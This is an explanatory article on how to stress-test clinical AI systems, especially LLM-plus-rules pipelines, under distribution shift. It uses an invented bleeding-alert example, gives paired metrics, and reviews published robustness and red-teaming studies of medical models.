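# Stress-testing clinical AI under distribution shift: evaluation designs for neuro-symbolic pipelines

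## Background: clinical pipelines, benchmarks and kinds of distribution shift

Clinical AI systems are programs that help with medical work, for example by extracting diagnoses from notes or warning a doctor about a dangerous prescription. Many recent ones contain a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in response to a prompt. Developers usually score such a system on an offline benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers on which the system runs once, outside clinical use. The patients, notes and guidelines in later use differ from those in the benchmark, and this difference is called distribution shift. A stress test changes the data in a specified way and measures how the system's behaviour changes.

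Some clinical systems are neuro-symbolic pipelines, which combine an LLM with an explicit, symbolic component. This component may be a table of rules, an ontology (a formal vocabulary of concepts and their relations), a knowledge graph (a network of facts about drugs, diseases and so on) or a solver that works out what follows from a set of formulas. The symbolic component gives the same output for the same input, and a pharmacist can read a rule and object to it. Rules act on facts, but clinical notes are prose, so the pipeline also needs a step that translates the prose into facts. A change in the data can make the LLM, the rules or the translation step fail.

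### An invented pipeline

No hospital runs the following pipeline. It is an invention, small enough to follow by hand.

An LLM reads a clinical note and writes out the patient's current drugs and diagnoses. A rule table holds two lists of its own: anticoagulants, which slow blood clotting (warfarin, apixaban), and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs or NSAIDs, a family of painkillers (ibuprofen, naproxen). A patient who takes one of each runs a higher risk of serious bleeding. The rule is

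$$\text{Alert} \leftarrow \text{takes}(a) \wedge \text{anticoagulant}(a) \wedge \text{takes}(n) \wedge \text{NSAID}(n)$$

and when it fires, the prescriber sees an alert with the diagnoses beside it.

For the note "Atrial fibrillation, on warfarin. Knee pain, started ibuprofen Monday," the LLM lists both drugs, the rule fires, and the alert is correct. If the note instead says "ibuprofen stopped in March" and the LLM still lists ibuprofen, the alert is false, although the rule worked as written. If the patient takes edoxaban instead of warfarin, and that anticoagulant is missing from the table, no alert comes even when the LLM extracts every drug correctly.

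### Error on one distribution and on another

Write $x$ for a note, $y$ for the correct answer (alert or no alert), $f$ for the whole pipeline, and $\ell$ for a loss that is 1 when the pipeline is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let $P$ be the source distribution, from which the benchmark's cases come, and $Q$ the shifted distribution at the place of use. The expected errors are

$$\varepsilon_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad \varepsilon_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

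A benchmark score estimates the first quantity. Adding more cases from $P$ makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce uncertainty about the second quantity.

A hypothetical example shows how much a pipeline's error can differ between the benchmark distribution $P$ and a hospital. Suppose 5% of the benchmark notes give drugs by brand name, and the pipeline fails on 80% of those and makes no other mistakes. Its error on $P$ is 4%. At a hospital where half the notes use brand names, its error is 40%. At a hospital where none do, its error is zero, so a shift can also make a system look better. The 4% was correct for the benchmark, but it was an average over a mix of notes, and the error changes when the mix does.

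There is a ceiling on the damage. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\varepsilon_Q(f) \le \varepsilon_P(f) + d(P,Q),$$

where $d(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of cases. In the example $d$ is 0.45, if the notes are otherwise alike, and the ceiling is 49%. Theorists have long looked for useful bounds of this shape, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) sets out to bound target error by source error plus a measure of shift when the label itself is random given the input. That case matters in medicine, because two patients with identical notes may need different answers if the note leaves out, say, kidney function. None of this lets anyone read $\varepsilon_Q$ off a benchmark, though, since computing $d$ takes information about $Q$.

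In *A roadmap for medical large language models*, Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn that strong benchmark performance does not guarantee stable behaviour in real use. They treat mismatch between settings as a separate problem from changes in medical knowledge over time.

### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)P(y\mid x) = P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

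In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not, so $P(x) \neq Q(x)$ while $P(y\mid x) = Q(y\mid x)$. At the brand-name hospital, for example, a patient on Coumadin and Advil needs the same alert as a patient on warfarin and ibuprofen, because these are the same drugs.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common a condition is: $P(y) \neq Q(y)$ while $P(x\mid y) = Q(x\mid y)$. In the disease example of *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), patients with the disease have the same distribution of symptoms in both datasets, and only the share of patients who have it differs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, demographic change and evolving practice among the causes. Influenza causes much the same symptoms in January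 as in July, but it is more common in January, so by Bayes' rule a patient with a fever and a cough is more likely to have it then. A shift in prevalence also changes the share of a system's alerts that are correct, even when the system is as accurate as before on patients with the condition and on those without it.

The third kind is concept shift, in which the relation between the findings and the correct answer changes, so that $P(y\mid x) \neq Q(y\mid x)$. For example, if a hospital revises its guideline so that an NSAID gel rubbed on the skin no longer calls for an alert, the same note now has a different correct answer. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes concept shift to new diagnostic criteria, guidelines or outcome definitions and ranks it as the most severe form, because the function the model learned is no longer correct. Concept shift can also occur between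 hospitals at the same point in time. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives as causes differing standards of care between centres and patient characteristics that the dataset does not record.

Concept shift is directly relevant to systems with a built-in guideline. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* reports 96.7% accuracy for a system managing acute cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), against 82.3% for general surgeons, 78.7% for gastroenterologists and 71.0% for emergency physicians. The test measured agreement with guidelines, and the system's knowledge base was the 2018 edition of the Tokyo Guidelines. The result is good evidence that the system applies that edition faithfully, but it does not measure accuracy on cases where a later edition would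 change the correct answer.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the sources of shift occur together more often than not. For example, new eligibility criteria for a patient sample can change the inputs, the prevalence and the relation between inputs and answers at once. The paper also warns that a lack of visible differences between two datasets does not prove that nothing shifted.

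Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, measured shift over time in MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 40,000 patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained a separate model on each year's admissions to predict death in hospital, then tested every model on all twelve years. Both the data and the models' performance fell into two clusters of years, roughly before and after the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The change of edition was associated with worse performance, even though the researchers had first grouped the codes of both editions (about 13,000 in the old, 68,000 in the new) into common chapters. The anonymised admission years can be off by one, and other things may have changed at the hospital around the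 same time, so the study does not isolate the effect of the coding change. The models were ensembles of decision trees, not LLMs, but a rule table keyed to the old codes would also have needed updating when the hospital changed editions.

### Four ways of joining an LLM to rules

The main survey of these systems, *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, preprint, February 2026), reviewed 21 studies and sorted them into four patterns by how much control the symbolic component has over the LLM's output.

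In *structured output*, the LLM produces facts and a symbolic system processes them without checking them. Of all the patterns, this one gives the symbolic system the least authority over the LLM. The invented pipeline belongs here because its rule table, which alone decides whether to alert, cannot reject a wrong drug list.

*Rule-guided generation* puts the rules into the prompt. A version of the invented pipeline would give the LLM the note and the rule "never combine an anticoagulant with an NSAID", then ask whether to alert. The LLM will usually follow the rule, but this design does not guarantee it.

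*Knowledge retrieval* looks up relevant entries in a structured source, typically a knowledge graph, and adds them to the prompt. The LLM would receive the note plus the graph's entries on warfarin and ibuprofen. The LLM still determines the final answer.

In *iterative validation*, the symbolic component can reject the LLM's drafts. Suppose the LLM has to suggest a painkiller for a patient on warfarin, and it drafts "naproxen". The rule table finds the clash with warfarin and returns the draft with the error attached, and the LLM tries again. If no draft passes within a set number of rounds, the pipeline abstains, meaning that it gives no answer and hands the case to a person. The check runs on the facts the LLM extracted, so naproxen passes if the LLM missed the warfarin. This weakness matters for every kind of distribution shift.

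Whether all four deserve the name "neuro-symbolic" is a matter of dispute. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, observe that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and propose a strict one, in which inference means computing

$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \int_{\Omega'} l(\varphi,\omega)\, b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)\, dm(\omega).$$

Here $\varphi$ is a logical formula, $\omega$ is one way of assigning values to the facts in it, $l$ selects the assignments that satisfy the formula, $b_\theta$ is the degree of belief in each assignment (often from a neural network), and $m$ is a measure over assignments. With simple true-or-false facts, the integral is a sum. If a model gives 0.9 to "takes warfarin" and 0.8 to "takes ibuprofen", and the two are independent, the formula "takes both" gets 0.72. The invented pipeline passes on lists without probabilities, which amounts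 to putting all the belief on one assignment. The role of $l$ is less clear in a system that looks up graph entries and pastes them into a prompt.

Others define neuro-symbolic systems more broadly. Saxena and Gaur (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation*, include retrieval guided by a knowledge graph, while Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, list this case among the open questions of definition. Gorenshtein and colleagues include graph retrieval but exclude retrieval over plain text. They use four categories, whereas van Harmelen (2026), in *Design patterns for neuro-symbolic medical decision support systems*, reduces some 40 systems to five basic architectures. The broader definition is more useful for testing because a knowledge graph can go out of date whether or not retrieval from it counts as reasoning.

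### How much the review's numbers support

The evidence base is small. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. Gorenshtein and colleagues asked a much narrower question and kept 21 of 3,166 records. Fourteen of the 21 reported quantitative comparisons with a baseline, with a median relative gain of 21.9%.

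| Pattern | Median gain over baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | 9% | 7.7–9.9% |
| Rule-guided generation | 16% | 3.1–82.0% |
| Knowledge retrieval | 26% | 3.7–125.6% |
| Iterative validation | 40% | 5.3–60.5% |

Gorenshtein and colleagues take this gradient to suggest that the power to reject outputs improves performance more than the power only to inform them. They may be right, but the table is weak evidence because its fourteen studies are split into four groups, with only a handful in each, and the groups' ranges overlap heavily. The top figure, for a system that triages patient messages, is also uncertain. The review's own table of studies lists that system's gain as 226%, which matches a rise in F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.27 to 0.88.

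The larger problem is that each study chose its own task, metric and baseline. Relative gains depend on the baseline. A system that starts at 80% accuracy can gain at most 25%, while one that starts at 27% can more than triple its score. One of the strongest iterative-validation results comes from a sleep-disorder system that checks diagnoses in Prolog, a logic programming language, and reached 99.5% accuracy against 82.6% for the baseline. Written diagnostic criteria are unusually well suited to this kind of checking. Gorenshtein and colleagues also list Llama3-8B as that system's LLM and GPT-3.5 as its comparator, so the comparison changes the model along with the rules. Isolating the effect of the symbolic component's authority would require a study that keeps the cases, LLM and knowledge base fixed and varies only whether that component can reject an answer.

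The quality ratings also need care, because the review's text and its study-by-study table disagree. The text rates all 21 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of their analysis, where 19 rate as high. The table gives only six studies a high overall rating and only three a high rating for analysis. Peer review may settle which counts are correct. The review is less ambiguous about external validation, reporting that nine of the 21 studies tested their system on an independent dataset. The other twelve provide an estimate of $\varepsilon_P$ but no corresponding estimate for any $Q$.

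Iterative validation is also slower and more expensive to run. The review reports response times of 2 to 88 seconds per query and cost increases of up to 100-fold, with the largest increase in a system that extracts terms from cancer notes. Other designs can also be slow, and one graph-retrieval system took about 70 seconds.

The failures reported in the 21 studies were mostly in parts of the pipeline that a distribution shift would affect. Eight studies described knowledge that lagged behind current evidence. Seven described errors in linking text to concepts, including a hepatology system that could not match the phrase "liver gunk" to anything in its graph. In six, the symbolic component failed to catch false statements from the LLM, such as the claim that exercise causes sepsis. Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that many failures in these pipelines are "less about reasoning and more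 about drift", and they call for stress tests under distribution shift.

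## How a stress test differs from an offline benchmark

An offline benchmark and a stress test can start from the same cases and run the same pipeline, but they differ in what they vary, what they score and what conclusions the scores can support.

| | Offline benchmark | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester samples | Cases from one source | Cases from one source, plus a changed version of each |
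| What varies | Nothing by design, though cases differ from each other in many ways at once | One stated feature of the data, such as how notes name drugs |
| What stays fixed | The cases, the correct answers and the scoring | The pipeline, its settings and the rest of each case |
| What the tester scores | The share of correct answers | The difference between the two versions of each case |
| What claim the result supports | The error rate on cases like these | How much damage this change does, at this size |

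The table describes the paired form of the test. When the change is a move to another hospital, there is no second version of each patient's note, so the tester has to compare groups of patients instead.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses of AI into five categories, including decision support, note writing and patient communication. It covers far more clinical work than a licensing exam does, but each score is still an average over a given set of cases. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that developers should use benchmarks only to find candidate models and never to justify deployment. Stress tests supply some of the further evidence needed for deployment, but only about the changes their designers thought to include.

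### A stress test step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to use the hypothetical bleeding-alert pipeline, but its doctors use brand names for drugs, while the benchmark's notes use generic names. A tester could proceed as follows.

1. Name the shift: brand names instead of generic names.
2. Build the changed cases. Take 100 benchmark notes and replace warfarin with Coumadin, ibuprofen with Advil and so on, leaving every other word alone.
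3. State the expected behaviour. The drugs are the same, so the correct answer is too. This makes the edit a label-preserving change.
4. Run both versions of every note with the same LLM, prompt, settings and rule table. Save the extracted drug list as well as the final alert.
5. Compare the two outputs within each pair.

Saving the drug list that the LLM extracts matters because, without it, evaluators can't tell whether an alert was missed because the LLM overlooked Coumadin or because the LLM extracted it correctly but the rule table had no entry for it. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) similarly argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks for LLM systems that carry out clinical workflows should assess reasoning and the safety of the process, not only final outputs.

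Testers have to write down the expected behaviour before the run, because the same output can be a pass in one test and a failure in another. If a tester changes "started ibuprofen Monday" to "stopped ibuprofen in March", the alert should disappear. If the tester deletes the drugs from the note, the best output may be an abstention.

Pairing the notes keeps differences between patients from distorting the comparison. If the tester had compared 100 notes that used generic names with 100 different notes that used brand names, the second group might have contained sicker patients with longer drug lists. The difference in accuracy would then have reflected both the drug names and the patients.

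The stress test measures how often the pipeline fails on changed cases. Estimating a hospital's error rate also requires knowing how common such cases are there, which has to come from the hospital's own records. For example, if a pipeline fails on 80% of notes with brand names and on no others, its accuracy would drop from 100% to 20% in this test, where every note uses a brand name. The drop would be smaller at a hospital where only some notes do.

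### Paired drop and flip rate

Take $n$ pairs, with $x_i$ the original case and $x'_i$ the changed one. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the pipeline is correct on the original and 0 if not, and let $c'_i$ be the same for the changed version, scored against its own correct answer. Write $n_{10}$ for the number of pairs that go from correct to wrong and $n_{01}$ for the number that go from wrong to correct. The paired drop is

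$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - c'_i) = \frac{n_{10}-n_{01}}{n},$$

and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the output changes at all:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i)\neq f(x'_i)].$$

Suppose a pipeline is right on 80 of 100 original notes. After a label-preserving edit, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong and 8 of the other 20 right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, so $D$ is 4 percentage points. But $F$ is 20%, because a detail that should not have mattered changed the alert on 20 of the 100 notes. The two accuracies alone would make the pipeline look nearly stable.

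The two directions deserve to be reported separately even when they cancel, because removing eight false alerts does not make twelve newly missed bleeding risks acceptable. A third figure, $n_{10}$ divided by the number of originally correct cases, is 15% here. Studies that test only the questions a model first answered correctly report this figure, which necessarily excludes every case that improves.

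With more than two possible answers, an output can change from one wrong answer to another, which raises $F$ without affecting $D$. If the edit is supposed to change the correct answer, a high flip rate may be desirable, and the tester has to check the outputs against the new answer key instead.

### Robustness specifications

A tester could alter a clinical note in endless ways. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes listing in advance the scenarios that matter for a particular task. This list, called a robustness specification, is based on the mechanism that degrades the data and the measure of performance that needs protection. It governs the test and is separate from any written statement of what the pipeline's rules must do.

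Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models (large models trained on biomedical or health data and usable for many tasks) and found no robustness assessment for about 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33.3% of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets. They consider this a convenient proxy but not a guarantee, because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. Only 9.8% of the models were evaluated on data from external sites, and 5.9% on shifted data.

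Computer scientists often define the size of a change by a distance, such as the number of characters edited. This is mathematically convenient, but Xian and colleagues object that nothing ensures the resulting test cases are realistic. In clinical text, for example, "not on warfarin" and "now on warfarin" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. Replacing "warfarin" with its brand name, "Coumadin", changes most of the letters but keeps the meaning the same.

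One robustness specification, sketched for a chatbot that sells over-the-counter medicines, covers conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, drug interactions, dosage limits, typos, paraphrases and drugs that do not exist. In some entries, such as a request for a prescription drug, the chatbot should refuse. The sketch is useful as a list of scenarios but sets no pass mark. An entry for the invented pipeline could replace every generic drug name with a brand name sold locally and set a pass mark of at most one newly missed alert per 100 notes that originally produced a correct alert.

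Fixing the entry beforehand also limits testers' freedom to pick results that suit them. A vendor who tries thirty edits and publishes only the five that did no harm has shown very little, and so has a critic who publishes only the five worst. The pass mark also has to be set beforehand, or testers could decide that a six-point drop is acceptable after seeing it.

Xian and colleagues suggest different robustness specifications for different subsystems of a multi-part system, so that testers can find bottlenecks and cascading failures. In a neuro-symbolic pipeline, the drug extractor might have to handle abbreviations, and the rule table might have to cover newly approved drugs. The full pipeline would still need its own specification, because a small extraction error can remove an alert.

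### Removing and swapping images

Gu (2025) used questions from medical image benchmarks, including sets from JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), to test models that accept both images and text. The study is the September 2025 preprint of the *Nature Medicine* paper *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications* (2026).

One test removed the image from NEJM questions that had been manually selected as requiring it. A model that relied on the image should then score around 20%, the chance level, or decline to answer. Another test kept the question and answer options but replaced the image with one that supported a different option, so the correct answer changed and the model's answer should have changed too. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the two tests used different subsets of questions.

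| Model | Image present | Image removed | Original image | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

GPT-4o ranked last on plain accuracy, at 3.4%, because it mostly refused to choose an answer without the image. A doctor would arguably want it to refuse, so evaluators need to state the expected behaviour.

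Gu attributes the other models' above-chance results to shortcuts, meaning patterns in the text that correlate with the right option. A further test supports part of this explanation. Replacing all four wrong options with new plausible ones lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the image to 20.0%, which is chance. The change should have had much less effect if the model had simply memorised the correct answers. But the result does not prove that the model was using the text illegitimately. A patient's age and symptoms can make some options unlikely even without the image, and the new options may have fitted the text better than the old ones.

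The swapped-image result is harder to excuse because GPT-5 lost almost 32 points on questions that included the decisive evidence. Gu sees this as a sign of memorised links between images and answers. Alternatively, the text, written for the original patient, may sometimes have conflicted with the new image. Physicians' scores on the same swapped questions would help distinguish these explanations.

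The size of a drop also depends on the benchmark. When images were removed, GPT-5's score fell 13.3 points on the wider NEJM set but only 3.7 on JAMA. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged JAMA to be mostly solvable from text, so the small drop there is weak evidence that the model is robust.

Gu also shuffled the order of the answer options, a label-preserving change. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without images and rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with them. These percentages are consistent with a set of 175 questions, in which case the differences are ten and eight questions, respectively. Differences of that size could come from the shuffle or from variation between runs of the same model on the same questions.

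### Editing questions until the model fails

Gu applied the same edits to every model. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, instead let an LLM choose the edits in response to each model's answers. Their framework, DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), automates red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Its robustness tests covered 16 models, whose dated versions range from August 2024 to June 2025.

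The audit began with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, on which the models' median score was 86%. Pan and colleagues then told the models that more than one option could be correct, which lowered the median to 80%, and kept this instruction for all later tests. For each model, they sampled 100 questions that it had initially answered correctly. An attacking agent built on o3 had up to five rounds per question to make the model answer incorrectly. In each round, the agent could see the model's earlier answers and applied one or more of six edits to the original question. It stopped at the first wrong answer.

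Three of the edits change the correct answer:

- *Answer negation* replaces the correct option with "none of the options are correct" or similar wording.
- *Question inversion* asks, for example, which treatment is not the best.
- *Physiological impossibility* inserts a value such as a body temperature of 48 °C and adds an option stating that the text contains impossible information.

The other three tools add material around the case: extra wrong options, irrelevant details such as a relative's diagnosis, or sentences that nudge the model towards a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues write that all six tools alter the correct answer, but by their own description, adding irrelevant details leaves it unchanged.

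The models failed on 94% of the questions they had first answered correctly (described as a median in the article's text and a mean in a figure caption). Even o4-mini, the most resilient, failed on 69%. Inverting the question was the most damaging edit, with an average failure rate of 60%.

The 94% comes from a test of whether an opponent with five attempts and these six tools could find a version that the model gets wrong. For most of these models the opponent could, which is worth knowing about a system that anxious patients or careless typists will use. The figure is not the failure rate that a hospital should expect, because the test does not measure how often ordinary notes contain such changes or whether the edits are clinically plausible.

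The test itself may also have caused some of the failures. The instruction about multiple correct options reduced the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 by more than 35% before any other edit. If the 100 starting questions were ones that a model had answered correctly under the original instruction, as the description suggests, the new instruction alone would have made it miss some of them. Faulty edits can also cause failures. Two physicians judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, 97% of those with impossible values and 86% of those with extra options. An invalid edit can leave a question with the wrong answer key, and because the search stops at the first mismatch between answer and key, such edits will be overrepresented among the recorded failures.

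A second audit is less exposed to these problems because it used open-ended cases and made one attempt at each rather than five. Pan and colleagues took 192 cases from HealthBench, a benchmark written by 262 physicians, and tested the six models that scored best on them. The agent picked a grading criterion that the model's response had met, rewrote the prompt once, and checked whether the new response still met it. On average, 76% of the new responses did not. The audit still tested only criteria that the model had met the first time.

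Both studies tested models without rules attached, so their percentages do not transfer to neuro-symbolic pipelines, but some of their edits do. A rule that rejects a temperature of 48 °C will catch every such value, provided the translation step passes the number on. A sentence about a relative who takes warfarin could lead the pipeline to put warfarin on the patient's own drug list, and the rule table would then raise a false alert. Question inversion has no obvious counterpart in a pipeline that always answers the same question.

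### An unchanged control for repeated attempts

An LLM may give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose, as an invented case, that a model has a 90% chance of being right on every question, independently each time. A tester keeps the questions it got right on the first run and asks them again without changing a word. It fails on 10% of them. If the tester asks ten more times and counts a question as failed after any wrong answer, the share is

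$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

So 65% of the questions "break" although nobody edited anything. With five further runs the figure is 41%.

The remedy is a control that gives the unchanged questions the same number of attempts, with the same settings, conversation format and stopping rule. If a ten-attempt search with edits breaks 80% of the questions and the control breaks 65%, the edits account for 15 of the 80 percentage points.

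Accuracy on a single run cannot replace this control. A different model could also score 90% by always getting the same nine-tenths of the questions right and always getting the rest wrong. On the questions it first got right, there would be no failures in the control, so every failure after an edit would be attributed to the edit.

Terminology can hide the distinction between consistency and robustness. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* defines robustness as stable performance under changes such as typos, or reproducible answers to identical queries. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* uses "reliability" for consistent outputs and "robustness" for performance that holds up under changed conditions. Separate terms are better for stress testing because a tester needs to measure reliability to estimate robustness.

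Random variation probably explains only a small part of the 94%, although the account of the MedQA audit does not describe a control with the same number of attempts on unchanged questions. Pan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM picks its words, to zero for every model except o3, whose interface does not offer the setting. Repeated answers should then mostly agree. Even the unstable model in the invented example would fail on only 41% of questions in five attempts, well below o4-mini's 69%. A control would still take little compute compared with the search itself, and would measure how much random variation contributes.

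The same study's bias test partly controlled for chance variation. The models answered each question five times before the edit and five times after it, and Pan and colleagues compared the majority votes. If a model is right 90% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right about 99% of the time, so chance alone would change the majority vote on fewer than 2% of questions.

In a neuro-symbolic pipeline with fixed rules, all of this variation comes from the LLM. If the pipeline uses iterative validation, the LLM may produce several drafts before the pipeline gives one answer. The tester should count each complete run as one attempt, since only the final answer reaches the clinician.

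### The complaint that the models were old

Pan and colleagues published in July 2026, but the newest dated model they tested was a preview from June 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same 94%. The complaint is correct about the numbers, which are too old to quote as failure rates for models in use at the end of 2026.

Higher benchmark scores do not show whether newer models still have the weakness, so they need new tests. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical tools on several medical benchmarks. Gu's results are a reason to be careful with such comparisons. GPT-5 is newer than o3 and beat it by almost seven points with the original images, but the two scored nearly the same after the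 swap.

Ashwin Ramaswamy of Mount Sinai Hospital and his team stress-tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in 2026, with 60 scenarios written by doctors. They varied details such as the patient's sex and comments from relatives to produce almost 1,000 cases. Dir.bg's *ChatGPT Health се оказва изключително слаб в разпознаването на животозастрашаващи състояния* reports that the system recommended staying at home or booking an appointment in more than half of the cases that needed immediate hospital care. An offline benchmark could also measure that error rate. The stress test additionally found that the system was almost 12 times as likely to play down the symptoms when a friend or relative had called them nothing serious. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people use the tool, and that its models keep improving.

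A tester who stores the edited cases and their answers can easily repeat the test on each new model, but stored cases can leak into training data. DAS avoids this by generating new edits on every run, which Pan and colleagues present as a protection against memorisation. But if a new model fails less often than the old one, the tester can't tell whether the model is better or the edits were easier without also running both models on the same saved cases.

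## Changing the wording and content of clinical text

The table below shows eight common edits to the invented note "Atrial fibrillation, on warfarin. Knee pain, started ibuprofen Monday." The correct output for this note is a bleeding alert.

| Edit | Change to the note | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation. Ibuprofen since Monday for a sore knee." | Still an alert |
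| Typing error | "on warfrain" | Still an alert, if a reader can tell which drug it is |
| Irrelevant detail | Add "Her sister drove her here." | Still an alert |
| Missing fact | "started (illegible) Monday" | Abstention, because the drug is unknown |
| Negation | "not on warfarin" | No alert |
| Changed number | Dose of ibuprofen goes from 400 to 440 mg | Still an alert, because the rule ignores doses |
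| Contradiction | Add "Says she takes no painkillers." | An alert or a question to the patient, as the hospital decides |
| False statement | Add "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin." | Still an alert |

The changed number is harmless only because this rule does not use numbers. Suppose a second rule warned about any INR above 4 (the INR is a blood test whose value rises as clotting slows). Raising an INR of 2.5 by 10% gives 2.75, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, but raising 3.8 by 10% gives 4.18, which now calls for a warning.

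False statements also vary in their effect. The one in the table is about medicine, and the rule table does not use it. A false statement about the patient, such as "warfarin stopped last year", does more damage because it changes the facts the rule uses. Nobody could tell from the note alone that it is false, so the tester has to decide whether to score no alert as correct, as the note implies, or an alert, as the patient's actual medication requires.

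### A careless paraphrase

Suppose a tester asks an LLM to paraphrase 100 notes like this one, and in 12 of them it changes "started ibuprofen Monday" to "started a painkiller Monday". Those 12 notes no longer support an alert, although the new sentence reads well and seems to mean the same thing. The painkiller could be paracetamol, which is not an NSAID. The phrase "on a blood thinner" would cause a similar problem because it can also refer to clopidogrel, which acts on platelets and is not on the rule's list of anticoagulants.

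Suppose a paraphrase replaces "ibuprofen" with "painkiller" in 12 of 100 notes, removing the detail that triggers an alert. A pipeline that reads every note correctly will drop those 12 alerts, and a tester who assumes that the paraphrase preserves the answer will report a flip rate of 12%. Another pipeline that guesses "ibuprofen" whenever it meets "painkiller" will have a flip rate of zero, so the test will rank the worse pipeline first. A clinician could catch most of these paraphrasing errors by writing down the correct output for each edited note without seeing the original or the pipeline's answer.

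### Typing errors, deleted words and added detail

Models can tolerate a fair amount of random damage to the text. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT, an older and smaller language model. All three judged the emotion in tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and the GPT model and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers introduced typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("decease" for "disease") and deleted words, each at three strengths. At the highest strength, they deleted half the words.

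Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons, and fell to less than half its original level in 15. These comparisons count each experiment in the two classification tasks four times, once each for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, although all four come from the same answers. Counting each combination of task, model, edit and edit strength once leaves 72 combinations. Among them, typing errors and sound-alike words never cut performance by more than half, while deletions did so in 4 of 24 combinations and caused a smaller drop in another 12.

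Joshi and colleagues scored every answer against the original label, even when the text had lost half its words. Some of the "failures" may therefore be reasonable responses to a text that no longer contained the answer. The improvements are also suspect. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", so the LLM's answer, "neoplasm", was marked wrong. After the edits damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the LLM gave the expected label. Joshi and colleagues explain that the edits removed a distractor, but the edits also removed the evidence for an answer that many doctors would accept.

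Adding a missing fact can legitimately change the answer. In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) took 21 patient profiles that mentioned radiation without details and made a second version of each that named a treatment type or location, such as the chest wall. Seven LLMs listed the side effects for both versions, and the lists shifted substantially. The side effects of radiation depend on where it goes, and the study's reference list, which oncologists helped to develop, maps them to locations. A good model should therefore revise its list when it learns the location. The researchers treat the shift as sensitivity to minor changes in documentation, but the amount of change alone is weak evidence about robustness. Precision and recall against the reference, which the study also measures, are better guides.

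In *Embeddings to Diagnosis*, Vijayaraj (2025) edited LLM-written notes and 90 real ones in four ways. Three of the edits deliberately alter meaning by replacing medical terms with a mask marker, negating symptoms or changing numbers by 5 to 15%. The fourth substitutes synonyms, which should preserve meaning. A separate language model converts each note into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from a compressed version of that list. Vijayaraj proposed measuring the latent diagnosis flip rate, which is the share of notes for which the classifier's prediction changes after an edit.

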